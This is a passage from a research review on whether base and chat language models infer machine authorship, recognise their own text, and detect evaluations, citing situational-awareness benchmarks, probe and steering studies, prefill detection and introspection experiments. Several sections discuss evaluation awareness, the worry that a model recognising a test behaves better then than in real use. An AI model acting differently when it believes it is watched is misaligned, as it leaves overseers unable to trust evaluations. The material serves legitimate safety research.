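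The largest collection of base models is in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026), which reports questionnaire answers from 206 open-weight models, 82 of them base models. The questionnaire has 48 scored items on two scales. One scale covers distress, loss of control and risky ambitions, with items such as "my emotions get out of control". The other covers warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning. Each model answered once as itself and once as a typical person.

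In a pilot test, base models gave usable answers only about 5% of the time in the chat format and about 50% of the time with plain completion. Plisiecki and colleagues therefore restricted base models to the numbers on the response scale. This made every answer valid, but it also prevented the models from replying that they were language models or that the question didn't apply.

Base models agreed with the distress items slightly more when answering as a typical person than as themselves, by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that took "yourself" to mean some ordinary person might give the same answers both times, so the gap could suggest that base models treat themselves as different from people. But people may also admit to less distress than they attribute to others, and a model imitating them would show the same gap. In the base version of Qwen3.5-35B, the gap was −0.02. After post-training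 it was 0.37, because the assistant denied distress for itself but still reported it for a simulated person.

Šekrst found a small difference in the opposite direction. Her OLMo base model gave sentences like "I feel anxious today" a higher probability than versions about someone else, by 0.15 nats per token. She points out that choosing a number on a scale and assigning probability to a sentence may measure different things. The two results are small and opposite in sign, so neither is good evidence that base models distinguish themselves from the people they imitate.

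The questionnaire also gives a rough test of whether larger base models more often infer that a machine is answering. If they do, they might claim less human distress. Distress scores fell with size in post-trained models (correlation −0.42) but not in base models (+0.11).

Base-model scores were noisier, with a reliability of 0.62 against 0.87, but that much noise would shrink a correlation of −0.42 only to about −0.35. The larger base models therefore did not behave like the larger assistants. The test is indirect, because a model imitating fictional machines might claim more distress. Plisiecki and colleagues also noticed the pattern in post-trained models only after collecting the data, and they gave every item in a fresh context, so the base models had none of their own writing to notice.

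## Situational-awareness tests on base and chat models

Unlike those in the feelings questionnaire, questions about a model's actual situation have correct answers. In 2024, Rudolf Laine, Owain Evans and colleagues collected about 12,000 such questions in the Situational Awareness Dataset. Evans, who leads an AI safety research group, discussed the results that August on the podcast The Inside View, in the episode *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. The most informative result for base models comes from a task in which a model describes itself without multiple-choice options.

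### What the dataset tests

Stanford AIMS Lab's *SAD* lists seven categories of task. Some questions are factual, such as "What architecture do you use?" Others ask what a language model can directly influence, whether the model or a person wrote a text, or whether a prompt comes from pretraining, fine-tuning or an evaluation. In a harder category, the prompt gives one instruction to AIs and another to humans, and the model must follow the one for AIs, for example by answering in German instead of English.

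Evans also describes two tasks that a model fails if it only writes what its training data makes likely. In the simpler one, it must repeat "0 1" fifty times and then write something that would almost never come next in pretraining text. In the other, it chooses two random words and must give one a 70% probability of being its next word and the other 30%. A correct transcript contains only one of the two words, so a model that imitated many such transcripts would spread its probability over all the words in them and fail. To pass, a model has to apply what it knows about next-token distributions to its own. These tasks resemble the camera-room example from Kulveit and colleagues, in which a person waves to find out which figure on the screens is them.

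### Base models against chat models

Base models generally scored much worse than models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The highest-scoring chat model, Claude 3.5, scored 54, and Evans estimated that about 90 was achievable. A prompt with basic facts about the model also raised scores.

Post-training teaches a model both what it is and how to follow instructions, so the gap between base and chat models doesn't show how much base models encode about themselves. A base model could encode that it is a language model and still fail the German task because it continues the instruction as text instead of following it.

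GPT-4 base nevertheless beat chance on quite a few tasks, which surprised Evans, who had thought pretraining might leave a model with very little situational awareness. But the margin can be small, since 55% accuracy on a two-choice task with 400 questions is enough to rule out guessing at the usual significance level. Some questions also reveal that a machine is answering, so a model that has read about language models could pick the right option without applying that knowledge to itself.

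### How GPT-4 base describes itself

The self-description task avoids that problem because its prompts never mention AI. One version asks the model to describe itself and its situation in concrete detail and in a set format. A longer version also asks how the situation came about and whether different stages led to it. The researchers sampled answers at temperature 1.

Evans expected GPT-4 base to answer as a person, as GPT-3.5 sometimes did, for example as a programmer called Bob who lives in Chicago. Some of GPT-4 base's answers were like that, but 15 of the 20 discussed AI. Some said "I'm a neural network" or "I'm an AI". In others, the speaker may have been a person who talked a lot about AI, or the model wrote code of the kind used for language models. Evans describes the answers as incoherent and strange, but is confident that AI came up much more often than chance would explain.

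With only 20 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 51% to 91%. The interval accounts for random variation in sampling, but not for the choice of prompts or for disagreement about what counts as discussing AI.

A bigger uncertainty is how often GPT-4 base brings up AI after a prompt on another subject. janus found that it tended to place texts on LessWrong, where AI is a common topic. If it mentioned AI in half of its answers to any unusual request, it would do so in 15 or more out of 20 only about 2% of the time. The questions probably prompted the mentions of AI, unless GPT-4 base talks about AI most of the time anyway.

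An essay about AI by a human narrator also counts towards the 15, even though it gets the speaker wrong, so the model's success rate at identifying itself must be below 75%. The interview doesn't give the number of answers in which the speaker was an AI.

### Is it the question or the model?

Evans considers two explanations. GPT-4 base might know at some level that it is an AI, or the questions might resemble those people ask AIs, and the model is predicting the likely reply, as it always does. He thinks the second is more likely and doubts that the model has any deeper or more systematic situational awareness.

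The mixed answers support him. A model with a stable belief about what it was shouldn't say that it is a person in some samples and a neural network in others. The longer prompt also contains clues, since people don't often ask each other what stages led to their current situation. However, he points out that GPT-4's pretraining data ended in 2021, when the web contained few conversations between people and AIs. The model would have had to learn the pattern from a few documents, such as science fiction and discussions of the Turing test, and recognise it in a prompt of about 100 words. He thinks this skill could contribute to situational awareness.

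Working out that a question is the kind people ask an AI is an inference about the context, so his explanation does not imply that the model inferred nothing, as is sometimes thought. The same odds rule applies as for inferring machine authorship. Suppose that one in a thousand requests for a self-description in the training data were addressed to a machine. For the model to give a 75% probability to a machine replying, the wording has to be about 3,000 times as likely in a request to a machine as in one to a person. That is about 8 nats of evidence, or an average of 0.08 nats per word over 100 words. Some words in the prompt, such as "stages", could plausibly supply much more than that average.

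The inference was also correct, because researchers were asking an AI the question. But the model could infer this without concluding that it was the AI being asked.

The result is much weaker evidence for janus's claim that base models notice their own text. People wrote the prompt, so any inference from it was about the question, not the model's own output. Checking where each answer first mentions AI would help to show whether the question or the model's own writing prompted the mention. If the question prompted it, it should usually come in the first sentence or two. If the model is noticing oddities in its own writing, mentions should become more frequent as the answer gets longer and less coherent.

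Asking for the same information in the style of a course form or a medical history would test Evans's explanation more directly. He notes that models sometimes treat the questions as a college exercise in which students describe themselves and how the course is going. If GPT-4 base almost always answered the reworded questions as a person, the original wording must have caused the AI answers. If it still often answered as an AI, his explanation would need revising.

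### Telling a test from ordinary use

One part of the dataset tests whether a model recognises that a prompt belongs to an evaluation. This ability, called evaluation awareness, has since become its own field of research. Researchers worry that a model that can recognise a test may behave better during it than afterwards. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) measured the ability in OLMo 3, whose developers published the weights after each stage of training, including those of the base model.

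They built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair gave the same task, but one framed it as ordinary use ("You are talking to a real user") and the other as a test ("You are talking to an AI evaluator"). The probe's direction was the average difference in the model's activations between the two framings. They then checked whether this direction also separated ordinary use from tests in prompts without either statement, using real ChatGPT conversations and questions from MASK, a benchmark that measures honesty.

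In the base models, the probe at the best layer ranked a random pair of one test prompt and one ordinary prompt correctly more than 70% of the time, while random directions stayed near 50%. Supervised fine-tuning strengthened the separation between the two kinds of prompt, and later stages hardly changed it. Fine-tuning also changed the probe's direction. The new direction's cosine similarity to the base model's was 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion one. Between any two later stages, the similarity was at least 0.998.

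To check whether the models said they were being tested, Heidari and colleagues sampled 3,000 answers to MASK prompts at each stage and had GPT-5.4 score them. Under the strict scoring rules, GPT-5.4 was to count only remarks about being evaluated or observed, and to choose the lower score when in doubt. The second set of rules required only a number from 0 to 100. The table gives the share of answers that scored above zero.

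| Stage | Strict rules, 7B | Strict rules, 32B | Loose rules, 7B | Loose rules, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.9% | 9.2% | 14.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% | 66.8% | 63.9% |
| Preference optimisation | 2.5% | 3.8% | 58.4% | 56.7% |
| Final reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% | 57.6% | 59.8% |

Under the strict rules, 99.5% and 99.1% of the base models' answers scored zero. The loose rules give much higher figures, but they seem to be picking up something other than recognition of a test. Heidari and colleagues read 80 answers from reasoning models that scored zero on the strict rules and at least 75 on the loose ones, and only four explicitly mentioned a test. In most of the others, the model was reasoning about a role it had been told to play. They didn't read base-model answers in the same way, so it is unclear why the loose rules flagged 9% to 15% of those.

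A low rate of such remarks is weak evidence about what a base model has inferred. MASK prompts often give the model a part to play, such as a shop manager answering a customer, and a person writing that scene would rarely add that it was a test. At every stage, the probe's score on a prompt also barely predicted whether the model would remark on being tested. But the encoded distinction can affect what a base model writes. When Heidari and colleagues steered activations towards the test side of the direction, the judge's scores rose at every stage, including in the base models.

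### What this says about authorship

These results show that pretraining alone can lead a model to encode information about a text's circumstances that the text doesn't state. That makes it more plausible that a base model could also encode machine authorship, but Heidari and colleagues didn't test this. Either a person or a language model can write a test question or an ordinary chat message, so knowing that a prompt is a test doesn't establish who wrote it. The researchers also read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had generated any text.

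In the example pair, "a real user" and "an AI evaluator" differ both in whether there is a test and in whether the other party is a person or an AI, so the direction may encode some of each. Adding pairs that mention a human evaluator and an AI user would separate the two and make the method a rough test of whether base models track who is speaking to them.

Authorship can also affect whether a model judges a transcript to be from a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had six chat models judge whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. All the transcripts came from real use, and each of the six models had generated some of them. All six judges found the transcripts by Claude models most like real use. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in the verdicts, when it should have explained none. Replacing up to nine of the last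 messages with new ones written by the judge didn't remove the effect.

The chat models' answers therefore depended partly on who wrote the text, even though the question was about something else. The models could have been responding to style without representing an author. Even so, a model could do well on an evaluation test partly by reacting to the habits of particular language models. Li and colleagues found this sensitivity in chat models, and the same experiment on base models would show whether it comes from pretraining.

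### Which stage adds what

Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, compared base and post-trained versions of models from several open families. The post-trained versions were better than their base versions at classifying 500 chat transcripts as tests or real use, by 0.05 to 0.17 in AUC. Making a model ten times as large raised AUC by only about 0.07. On this evidence, a model's ability to *answer* whether a transcript is a test comes mostly from post-training.

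Their probes, however, did equally well on average in base and post-trained models. They built the probes from pairs of test-like and ordinary prompts, much as Heidari and colleagues did, and tested them on a Situational Awareness Dataset task that asks a model whether its developers are currently overseeing it. Across the 11 base models in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen2 families that have a matching instruction-tuned version, the best probe's AUC averaged 0.72, the same as in the post-trained versions. The base version scored higher in seven of the 11 pairs. Laubrock found the same pattern for authorship, where post-training changed the answers far more than the encoding, though in that case it made the answers worse.

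Heidari and colleagues, by contrast, found that fine-tuning strengthened the encoding. The two studies used different models and test prompts, and picking the best of several dozen layers adds noise to both results. In Nayan and colleagues' models, the average over all layers was close to chance.

A base model that seems to know it is being tested may only be recognising surface features that test prompts tend to share, such as numbered options and formal wording. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts in which looking like a test no longer predicted being one, the best AUC for the models' answers fell from 0.714 to 0.622, and the score of the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491, which is no better than guessing. A neutral paraphrase of the oversight questions also significantly reduced the accuracy of 13 of 36 models.

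Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, looked at when models start to mention tests in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They gave each checkpoint the same 444 prompts, most of them harmful requests, and sampled eight responses to each. At the end of pretraining, only about 1.2% of the chains of thought mentioned being evaluated. The share of responses that completed a chain of thought rose from zero to 68% during pretraining, so the model learned the format without learning to remark on tests.

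Supervised fine-tuning sharply raised the rate at which OLMo 3 mentioned being evaluated, because the model copied its training data. DeepSeek-R1 had written the fine-tuning responses, and 21% of its responses to a set of 6,735 safety prompts mentioned being evaluated. In the preference data for the same prompts, only 8% of the preferred responses did, and OLMo 3's rate fell after preference training. Šekrst similarly found that the phrase "as an AI language model" became common only once it appeared in the text the model was trained to write.

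Imitation doesn't explain the last stage, reinforcement learning, as easily, because the model learns from scores on its own responses and has no written answers to copy. This stage raised the rate again, by about 1.5 times on average. Bharadwaj and Kirk couldn't trace the cause because the developers didn't release those responses. But the scores are feedback on the model's own writing, so the rise is at least consistent with Asvin G. and Lindsey's argument that feedback matters.

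A test of a model's access to its own activations points to a different stage of training. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers added the activation pattern for a concept to a model and checked whether its answers distinguished these trials from trials with nothing added. Base models' answers didn't. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability appeared with preference optimisation, even when the researchers applied it directly to the base model without supervised fine-tuning. That training uses answers prepared in advance, so at least one kind of self-monitoring can emerge in post-training without feedback on the model's own output.

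The failure of the base models is harder to interpret. The researchers asked them the question in plain text, with the turns labelled "User" and "Assistant". A base model continues such a dialogue with what a typical assistant would say, so an unusual pattern in its own activations is unlikely to decide the reply. The same objection applies to most of the tests in the Situational Awareness Dataset. The 20 answers from GPT-4 base are more informative about base models than its scores on the other tasks, because for those answers it only had to continue an open question.

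## Whether base models recognise their own output

A base model that can tell a test from ordinary use may still process its own text the same way as anyone else's. To show that a model recognises its own output, an experiment must find that the model treats that output differently from both human text and other models' text. Many experiments compare a model's text only with human text, so they can't distinguish recognising its own output from recognising machine-written text in general.

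### Asking a model whether it wrote a text

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, tested the base and chat versions of an 8-billion-parameter model. The models wrote summaries of news articles, answers based on Wikipedia and continuations of documents such as Reddit posts. They then read one text at a time, along with the instructions its writer had followed, and answered whether they had written the text. The table shows how often a model gave "Yes" a higher probability after its own text than after a human one, where guessing would give 50%.

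| Texts | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| One-sentence summaries of BBC articles | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Answers based on Wikipedia | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations of documents | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The chat model beat chance on everything except the Wikipedia answers, and the base model was at chance throughout.

Much of the chat model's success may come from recognising machine text in general. In a second experiment, it was shown two texts and asked to pick the one it had written. At first it could often pick its own text over one by another chat model, partly because its texts tended to be longer. When Ackerman and Panickssery cut all the texts to the same length, it mostly lost this ability, but it could still tell its own texts from human ones.

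The base model also used length, but it treated longer texts as someone else's when its own were longer. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that a model needs experience of its own outputs to know which style is its own, and that the chat model got this experience in post-training. This is plausible, because a base model learns to recognise authors from documents they wrote, and its own writing doesn't exist until pretraining is over. G. found signs that the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B recognises its own summaries with some of the same internal features it uses to recognise famous authors. A base model could have those features but no example of its own prose to match against.

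Ackerman and Panickssery also derived a "self-recognition" vector from the difference between the chat model's activations on its own texts and on human texts. Adding the vector as the chat model answered could make it claim to have written almost any text. Removing the vector cut the share of texts the model claimed from about half to under 30%.

When the base model read the same texts, the chat model's writing also activated this vector more than human writing did. But the strength of the activation was unrelated to the base model's answers, and removing the vector did not change them. Laubrock's base models showed a similar gap between what they encoded and how they answered. The base model here may have been encoding tone, though, since the texts that activated the vector most were cheerful and conversational, and those that activated it least were unpleasant or technical.

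In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of gap in three chat models with about 8 billion parameters each. When asked about a single text, the models judged its authorship correctly 39% to 49% of the time on average. Their method used examples with known authors to read authorship from the final layer, then edited the model's answer, which raised accuracy to between 66% and 88%. The method's accuracy for Qwen depended heavily on the other author, at 99.5% against human text, 94% against ChatGPT text and only 66% against Llama text. In the results, "base" means the unedited models, but all three had been post-trained.

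Chat models don't always succeed at these tasks either. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) had ten leading models write questions meant to help them recognise their own answers, then pick those answers from a set. The models showed no consistent self-recognition and tended to choose whichever answer they considered best, regardless of its source.

### Entropy as an implicit sign

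A model's predictions might differ on its own text even if the model can't report that it wrote the text. Asvin G. and Lindsey therefore measured the entropy of a model's predictions as it read a text. They count it as implicit recognition if average entropy is lower on the model's own text than on comparable text by others.

The largest reported difference is hard to interpret. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text, but the two sets of text differ in subject, style and format as well as in who wrote them.

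As a control, five chat models (Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B, Gemma-2-27B, DeepSeek-67B and Yi-1.5-34B) answered the same 20 questions, such as "How do vaccines work?" and "What is consciousness?". Llama then read every answer as the assistant's turn in a conversation, as the user's turn, and as plain text. Its entropy was much lower on its own answers than on the other models' answers in all three formats, and the gap was widest in the assistant's turn.

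Asvin G. and Lindsey tested whether Llama's answers were easier for any model to predict by having all five models read one another's answers in the assistant's turn. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers, which couldn't happen if one model's prose were the most predictable for all of them. The pattern held when they told all five models to write as a pirate or as a scientist.

When the base version of Llama-3.1-70B was given the same answers, its entropy on the chat version's answers was nearly the same as on the other models' answers. The format made only a modest difference.

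### How surprise lowers entropy

To find out where the gap comes from, Asvin G. and Lindsey fixed a context, added one possible next token at a time, and measured the entropy of the prediction that followed. Let H be the entropy before the token, H′ the entropy after it, and S the token's surprise, which is minus the log of the probability the model gave it. The results roughly fit a straight line:

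(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

When a model draws a token from its own prediction, the expected surprise is H, so S − H is how much more surprising the token was than expected. If a is 0.2, an invented value, and β is zero, a token half as surprising as expected lowers entropy by 10%, and one as surprising as expected leaves it unchanged.

The value of a was similar in the base and chat versions of Llama. The constant β was near zero when either version read web text, but strongly negative when the chat version was about to start an answer. At that point, a token made the chat model more confident even if it was only as surprising as expected.

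The equation helps explain why a base model wouldn't show a gap on its own text. On text the model samples at temperature 1, the first term averages zero and β is also near zero. At lower temperatures the text is less surprising, and the base model's entropy falls as it writes. Another model's answer will usually be more surprising to a chat model than its own, so the chat model's entropy will be higher when it reads that answer. This could produce much of the gap even if the model doesn't represent who wrote the text.

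One control suggests that surprise isn't the whole explanation. Asvin G. and Lindsey located the directions in the chat model's activations that track entropy and surprise, separately for conversations in which the model had written the assistant's turns and conversations in which a smaller Qwen model had written them. The format was the same, but the two sets of directions were nearly at right angles. The chat model therefore seems to process its own turns differently, though differences in style between the two models could contribute. The base model read only web text in this analysis, so it is unknown whether its directions would also change on its own output.

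### Training stage and size

The Llama comparison has only a base model and a finished chat model. OLMo 3 32B has public checkpoints in between, and Asvin G. and Lindsey ran each checkpoint on its own answers and on those of the five chat models. The table gives each checkpoint's entropy on its own text relative to its average entropy on the other models' text.

| Checkpoint | In the assistant's turn | In the user's turn or as plain text |
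|---|---|---|
| Base | About the same | About the same |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Lower | Higher |
| After preference optimisation | Lower | Lower |
| After reinforcement learning | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with the gap widening most here |

After supervised fine-tuning, the model was less confident on its own text than on other models' text when the text appeared outside the assistant's turn. This is hard to reconcile with a general ability to recognise its own writing.

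Other forms of self-monitoring can appear at a different stage of training. OLMo could notice a concept added to its activations only after preference optimisation. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers didn't produce this ability. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the model had to train on the contrast between preferred and rejected answers. A drop in entropy and an accurate report about internal states therefore probably depend on separate abilities, and a base model could have some form of one without the other.

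Asvin G. and Lindsey compared 11 chat models in four size classes. Models with about 2 billion parameters had roughly the same entropy on their own answers as on other models' answers. Larger models had lower entropy on their own answers, and the difference grew with each size class, reaching 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token at about 70 billion parameters. For scale, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 in the three-token example from the first section reduces entropy by 0.31 nats.

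The results for Llama 3 8B are weaker evidence about large base models because even chat models of that size show only a small entropy advantage. A much larger base model might succeed where an 8-billion-parameter one fails. But the size trend comes entirely from chat models, and companies may post-train their larger models differently, so it doesn't show that the ability would grow with size in base models. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo and 70-billion-parameter Llama base models both showed no gap.

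### Detecting an answer that someone else inserted

In prefilling, researchers write the opening of a chat model's answer and let the model continue from there. The inserted words sit where the model's own output would be, so a model that notices them is distinguishing its own output from someone else's. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that recent chat models sometimes flag such insertions, and that whether a model flags an insertion is partly independent of whether it resists it.

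Asvin G. and Lindsey studied how Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct recognises its own output. They told the model there was a 50% chance that someone else had written the beginning of its answer, and asked it at the end whether someone had. In one example, the user asks the model to think of a food, and the researchers begin the answer with "Haggis is". The model usually reports the insertion, because it would have chosen a different food.

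The researchers suspected that the model compares the answer with an intention it formed while reading the question. A model stores internal states for each earlier token and uses them to continue the text. So they replaced the stored states for the open question with those for a question that asked specifically about haggis. The stored intention then matched the inserted answer, and the model stopped reporting the insertion. Across five topics, its probability of answering "prefilled" fell from between 56% and 99% to below 1% for four topics and 16% for the fifth.

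Conversely, when the model had chosen the food itself, giving it the stored states from the haggis question could make it report an insertion that hadn't happened. This worked at some point in the answer for each of the eight topics tested.

The replacement worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model began its analysis, so the model makes the comparison when it has to give a verdict and doesn't keep a running record as it writes. The researchers then split the effect of the replacement into a part along the directions that track entropy and surprise, and a remainder. The entropy and surprise part didn't change the verdict, and the remainder reproduced the full change. Explicit detection therefore uses a different mechanism from the drop in entropy.

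Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found a similar dependence on earlier states in Claude Opus 4.1. The model read a sentence and was asked for the word that came to mind, but Lindsey forced it to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked afterwards, the model usually said this was an accident. If Lindsey had added the concept of bread to its activations while it read the sentence, the model often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it. Adding the concept after the forced answer did not have this effect.

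A base model has less to compare an inserted answer with, because its own answers are less predictable. When Asvin G. and Lindsey sampled 50 answers to each open question, the chat model kept returning to a few topics, while the base model spread its answers much more widely. As an invented example, suppose that 2% of the answers researchers insert are "haggis", and that a chat model would choose it once in 10,000 answers and a base model 2% of the time. Seeing "haggis" would then give the chat model 5.3 nats of evidence for an insertion and the base model none.

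Lindsey also tested whether pretrained models notice an added concept, and none did better than chance. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an added concept in about 40% of trials, whether or not researchers had added one.

### How much the base-model result shows

The best-known comparison, with Llama-3.1-70B, is limited evidence on whether base models recognise their own output, because the base model read answers written by its chat version. The base model showed no gap, which indicates that it doesn't single out the chat version's text, but this result doesn't show how it would read text it had generated itself.

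The OLMo experiment is more direct, because the base checkpoint read its own answers and showed no gap in entropy. But it compared those answers with text by chat models, which tends to be more uniform and may be easier to predict. If so, a base model would normally have higher entropy on base-model text, and an advantage on its own writing could cancel out that difference. Repetitive answers from the base model could bias the comparison the other way. Comparing OLMo's text with text by other base models would avoid the problem.

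Neither experiment could show whether base models detect machine authorship. Every text in the cross-reading came from a language model, so a base model that had correctly inferred this would also show no gap between its own text and the rest. janus claims that large base models notice that *a* language model is writing, which they could do without recognising their own output.

A model could also infer a machine author without any change in entropy. Suppose people choose among three possible words at 60%, 30% and 10%, while a machine chooses them at 30%, 60% and 10%. A model that switches from expecting a person to expecting a machine will change its prediction a lot, but the entropy will be 0.90 nats in both cases. With other numbers, entropy could even rise. Base models write varied text, so a model that recognises their prose need not become more confident in its predictions.

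There is good reason to expect base models to have little ability to recognise their own output. A base model is trained to match human text, so the better it does this, the less its own text differs from what it reads. It could check whether a text is more surprising than it expected, but this signal is faint. Suppose, for illustration, that human text is on average 0.05 nats per token more surprising than the model expects, while its own text is exactly as surprising as expected. If the standard deviation of surprise is about 1.5 nats per token, the model needs about 3,600 tokens before the difference is two standard errors from zero. Post-training makes the task much easier by giving a model a style and preferences that other writers don't share.

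The questions in the experiments also poorly matched the reports from Loom users. An answer about how vaccines work is unlikely to contain the contradictions and drifting plots that janus describes in long stories. A base model might detect nothing unusual in 20 encyclopaedic answers and still react to a story whose details have become inconsistent.

A fairer experiment would have several base models continue the same human-written openings for a few thousand tokens at temperature 1. Each model would then read every continuation, including the human author's. If a model recognised its own output, it would respond differently to its own continuation than to the other models', and if it recognised machine authorship, it would respond differently to the human continuation than to all the others. Measuring activations as well as entropy would detect a model that had changed its expectations without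 becoming more confident.

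## How model size, training data and prompt cues change the inference

In the odds calculation from the first section, the odds that a machine wrote the text depend on the model's prior and the evidence it gets from each token. A larger model may get more evidence from the same text. The training data sets the prior and teaches the model what machine text looks like. A sentence in the prompt can shift the prior before the model generates anything, and the sampling temperature changes the text that the model generates and then conditions on. Researchers have measured several of these effects separately, mostly in small models.

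### Naming the author of a comment

The most direct comparison of a weaker and a stronger base model concerns human authors. janus tested whether GPT-4 base could name people who had commented on a LessWrong post about evaluating language models. janus gave the model the text of a comment followed by "comment by" and read off the probabilities of the next token. The comments postdate the model's training data, so it couldn't have memorised them. The model gave Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI, a probability of about 92% for a comment he wrote, and Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, about 6% for one of hers.

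janus then ran the same prompts on davinci-002, a weaker base model with the same training cutoff date. GPT-4 base gave the correct name 4.19 nats more log-probability on Branwen's comment and 6.36 nats more on Barnes's, which makes the right name about 66 and 576 times as likely.

A model might give a well-known name a high probability regardless of the text, so janus also compared how probable each name was after its owner's comment and after the other person's. In GPT-4 base, Barnes's name was about 1,100 times as likely after her own comment as after Branwen's (7.00 nats), compared with about 4 times in davinci-002 (1.38 nats). For Branwen's name, the ratio was about 35 in GPT-4 base and 4 in davinci-002.

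A model that gets more evidence from a text about a human author probably gets more about a machine author too. Suppose each model got as much evidence for a machine author as it did for Barnes. Starting from a 1% prior and reading the same text, davinci-002 would then put the probability of a machine author at about 4%, and GPT-4 base at about 92%. janus makes the same connection, and lists several consequences of this ability, including a model identifying itself while it generates text.

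Two comments can't establish a trend, though, and Branwen is an easy author to identify. Another commenter pointed out that he had written more than 11,000 comments on LessWrong. The subject matter also narrowed the list of likely authors, and GPT-4 base gave substantial probability only to LessWrong users, although the prompt didn't name the site. One reader got Branwen's name from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a post-trained model, in nine of ten attempts, so recognising him doesn't require a model as capable as GPT-4.

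The large ratios also come from small probabilities. GPT-4 base has only a 6% chance of naming Barnes, and dividing that by 576 gives davinci-002 a chance of about 0.01%.

The inference from Branwen to a machine author is also uncertain. GPT-4 base was probably trained on thousands of his comments, but its training data ended in 2021, when the web contained little machine-written text.

### Separating size from training data

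Larger base models are usually newer, so their training data contains more text about language models and more text that language models wrote. Either difference could explain why, in janus's experience, GPT-4 base started to describe itself sooner than earlier models did.

The comparison with davinci-002 avoids part of this problem because the two models share a cutoff date. But OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model or the contents of its training data, so a larger or better-filtered corpus could also have produced the gain.

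Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) make a cleaner comparison in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, where they try to pick a text's author from a list of candidates. One model first rewrites every text in a neutral style. The researchers then give a second model both versions of a text by one candidate, followed by the neutral version of the disputed text, and measure the probability it assigns to the disputed text's original wording. They choose the candidate whose example makes that wording most probable. Because the prompt includes a sample of the candidate's style, the model doesn't need to have read the candidate in pretraining.

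The table shows how often the method picked the right author when the second model came from the Gemma or Llama family. The test sets come from PAN, an annual competition in text forensics.

| Test set | Gemma 1B | Gemma 4B | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction (2012) | 33.3% | 60.7% | 44.1% | 71.4% |
| Fan fiction (2018) | 46.4% | 63.3% | 52.2% | 70.5% |
| Fan fiction (2019) | 70.0% | 84.5% | 72.4% | 89.0% |
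| Corporate emails (2011) | 23.7% | 23.7% | 22.6% | 21.5% |

The larger model in each family was much more accurate on all three fiction sets. It was no better on the emails, and Miralles-González and colleagues think this is probably because the emails contain many errors and irregularities. Models in one family usually share much of their training data, so size probably accounts for most of the gain on fiction.

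All of these candidates were people, whereas the classifiers in *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) identify which family of language models wrote a text. Their accuracy rose as the Qwen2.5 model grew from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, with 10,000 labelled training texts per family at each size. This shows that larger models learn such distinctions better from labelled texts, but not that they make them unprompted.

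In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size, 6.9 billion parameters, on corpora that differed in how much they discussed well-behaved or badly behaved AI. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and a weaker effect remained after post-training. The study measured alignment, not whether models infer that a machine wrote their context, but the models are public, so researchers could test whether those trained on more text about AI make that inference sooner.

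Šekrst did not extend her phrase counts to Llama or Qwen, since each family would need a separate study of its own corpus. For most large models, nobody outside the company can do such counts, because the corpus isn't public. The Pythia models allow a cleaner test of size because they all trained on the same corpus, but that corpus contains so little machine-written text that even a large Pythia model had little opportunity to learn what it looks like.

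### How much machine text is on the web

Much of the text in pretraining corpora comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of its usable pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The researchers sampled more than 5 million pages from 2019 to 2026, ran two AI detectors on them (one only on English pages), and corrected for each detector's error rates on different kinds of page. The share was near zero before 2022. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

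Chavda and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found a lower share, with significant signs of AI authorship on only 10% of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. A likely reason is that they reported the share a single detector flagged, without correcting for the pages it misses. The restriction to English doesn't explain the lower figure, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on English pages than on others.

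The share is higher among new pages. In the same July crawl, Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on 35% of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code, and those pages aren't a random sample. An abstract quoted in FlowingData's *estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026) also gives a figure of roughly 35% for websites newly published by mid-2025.

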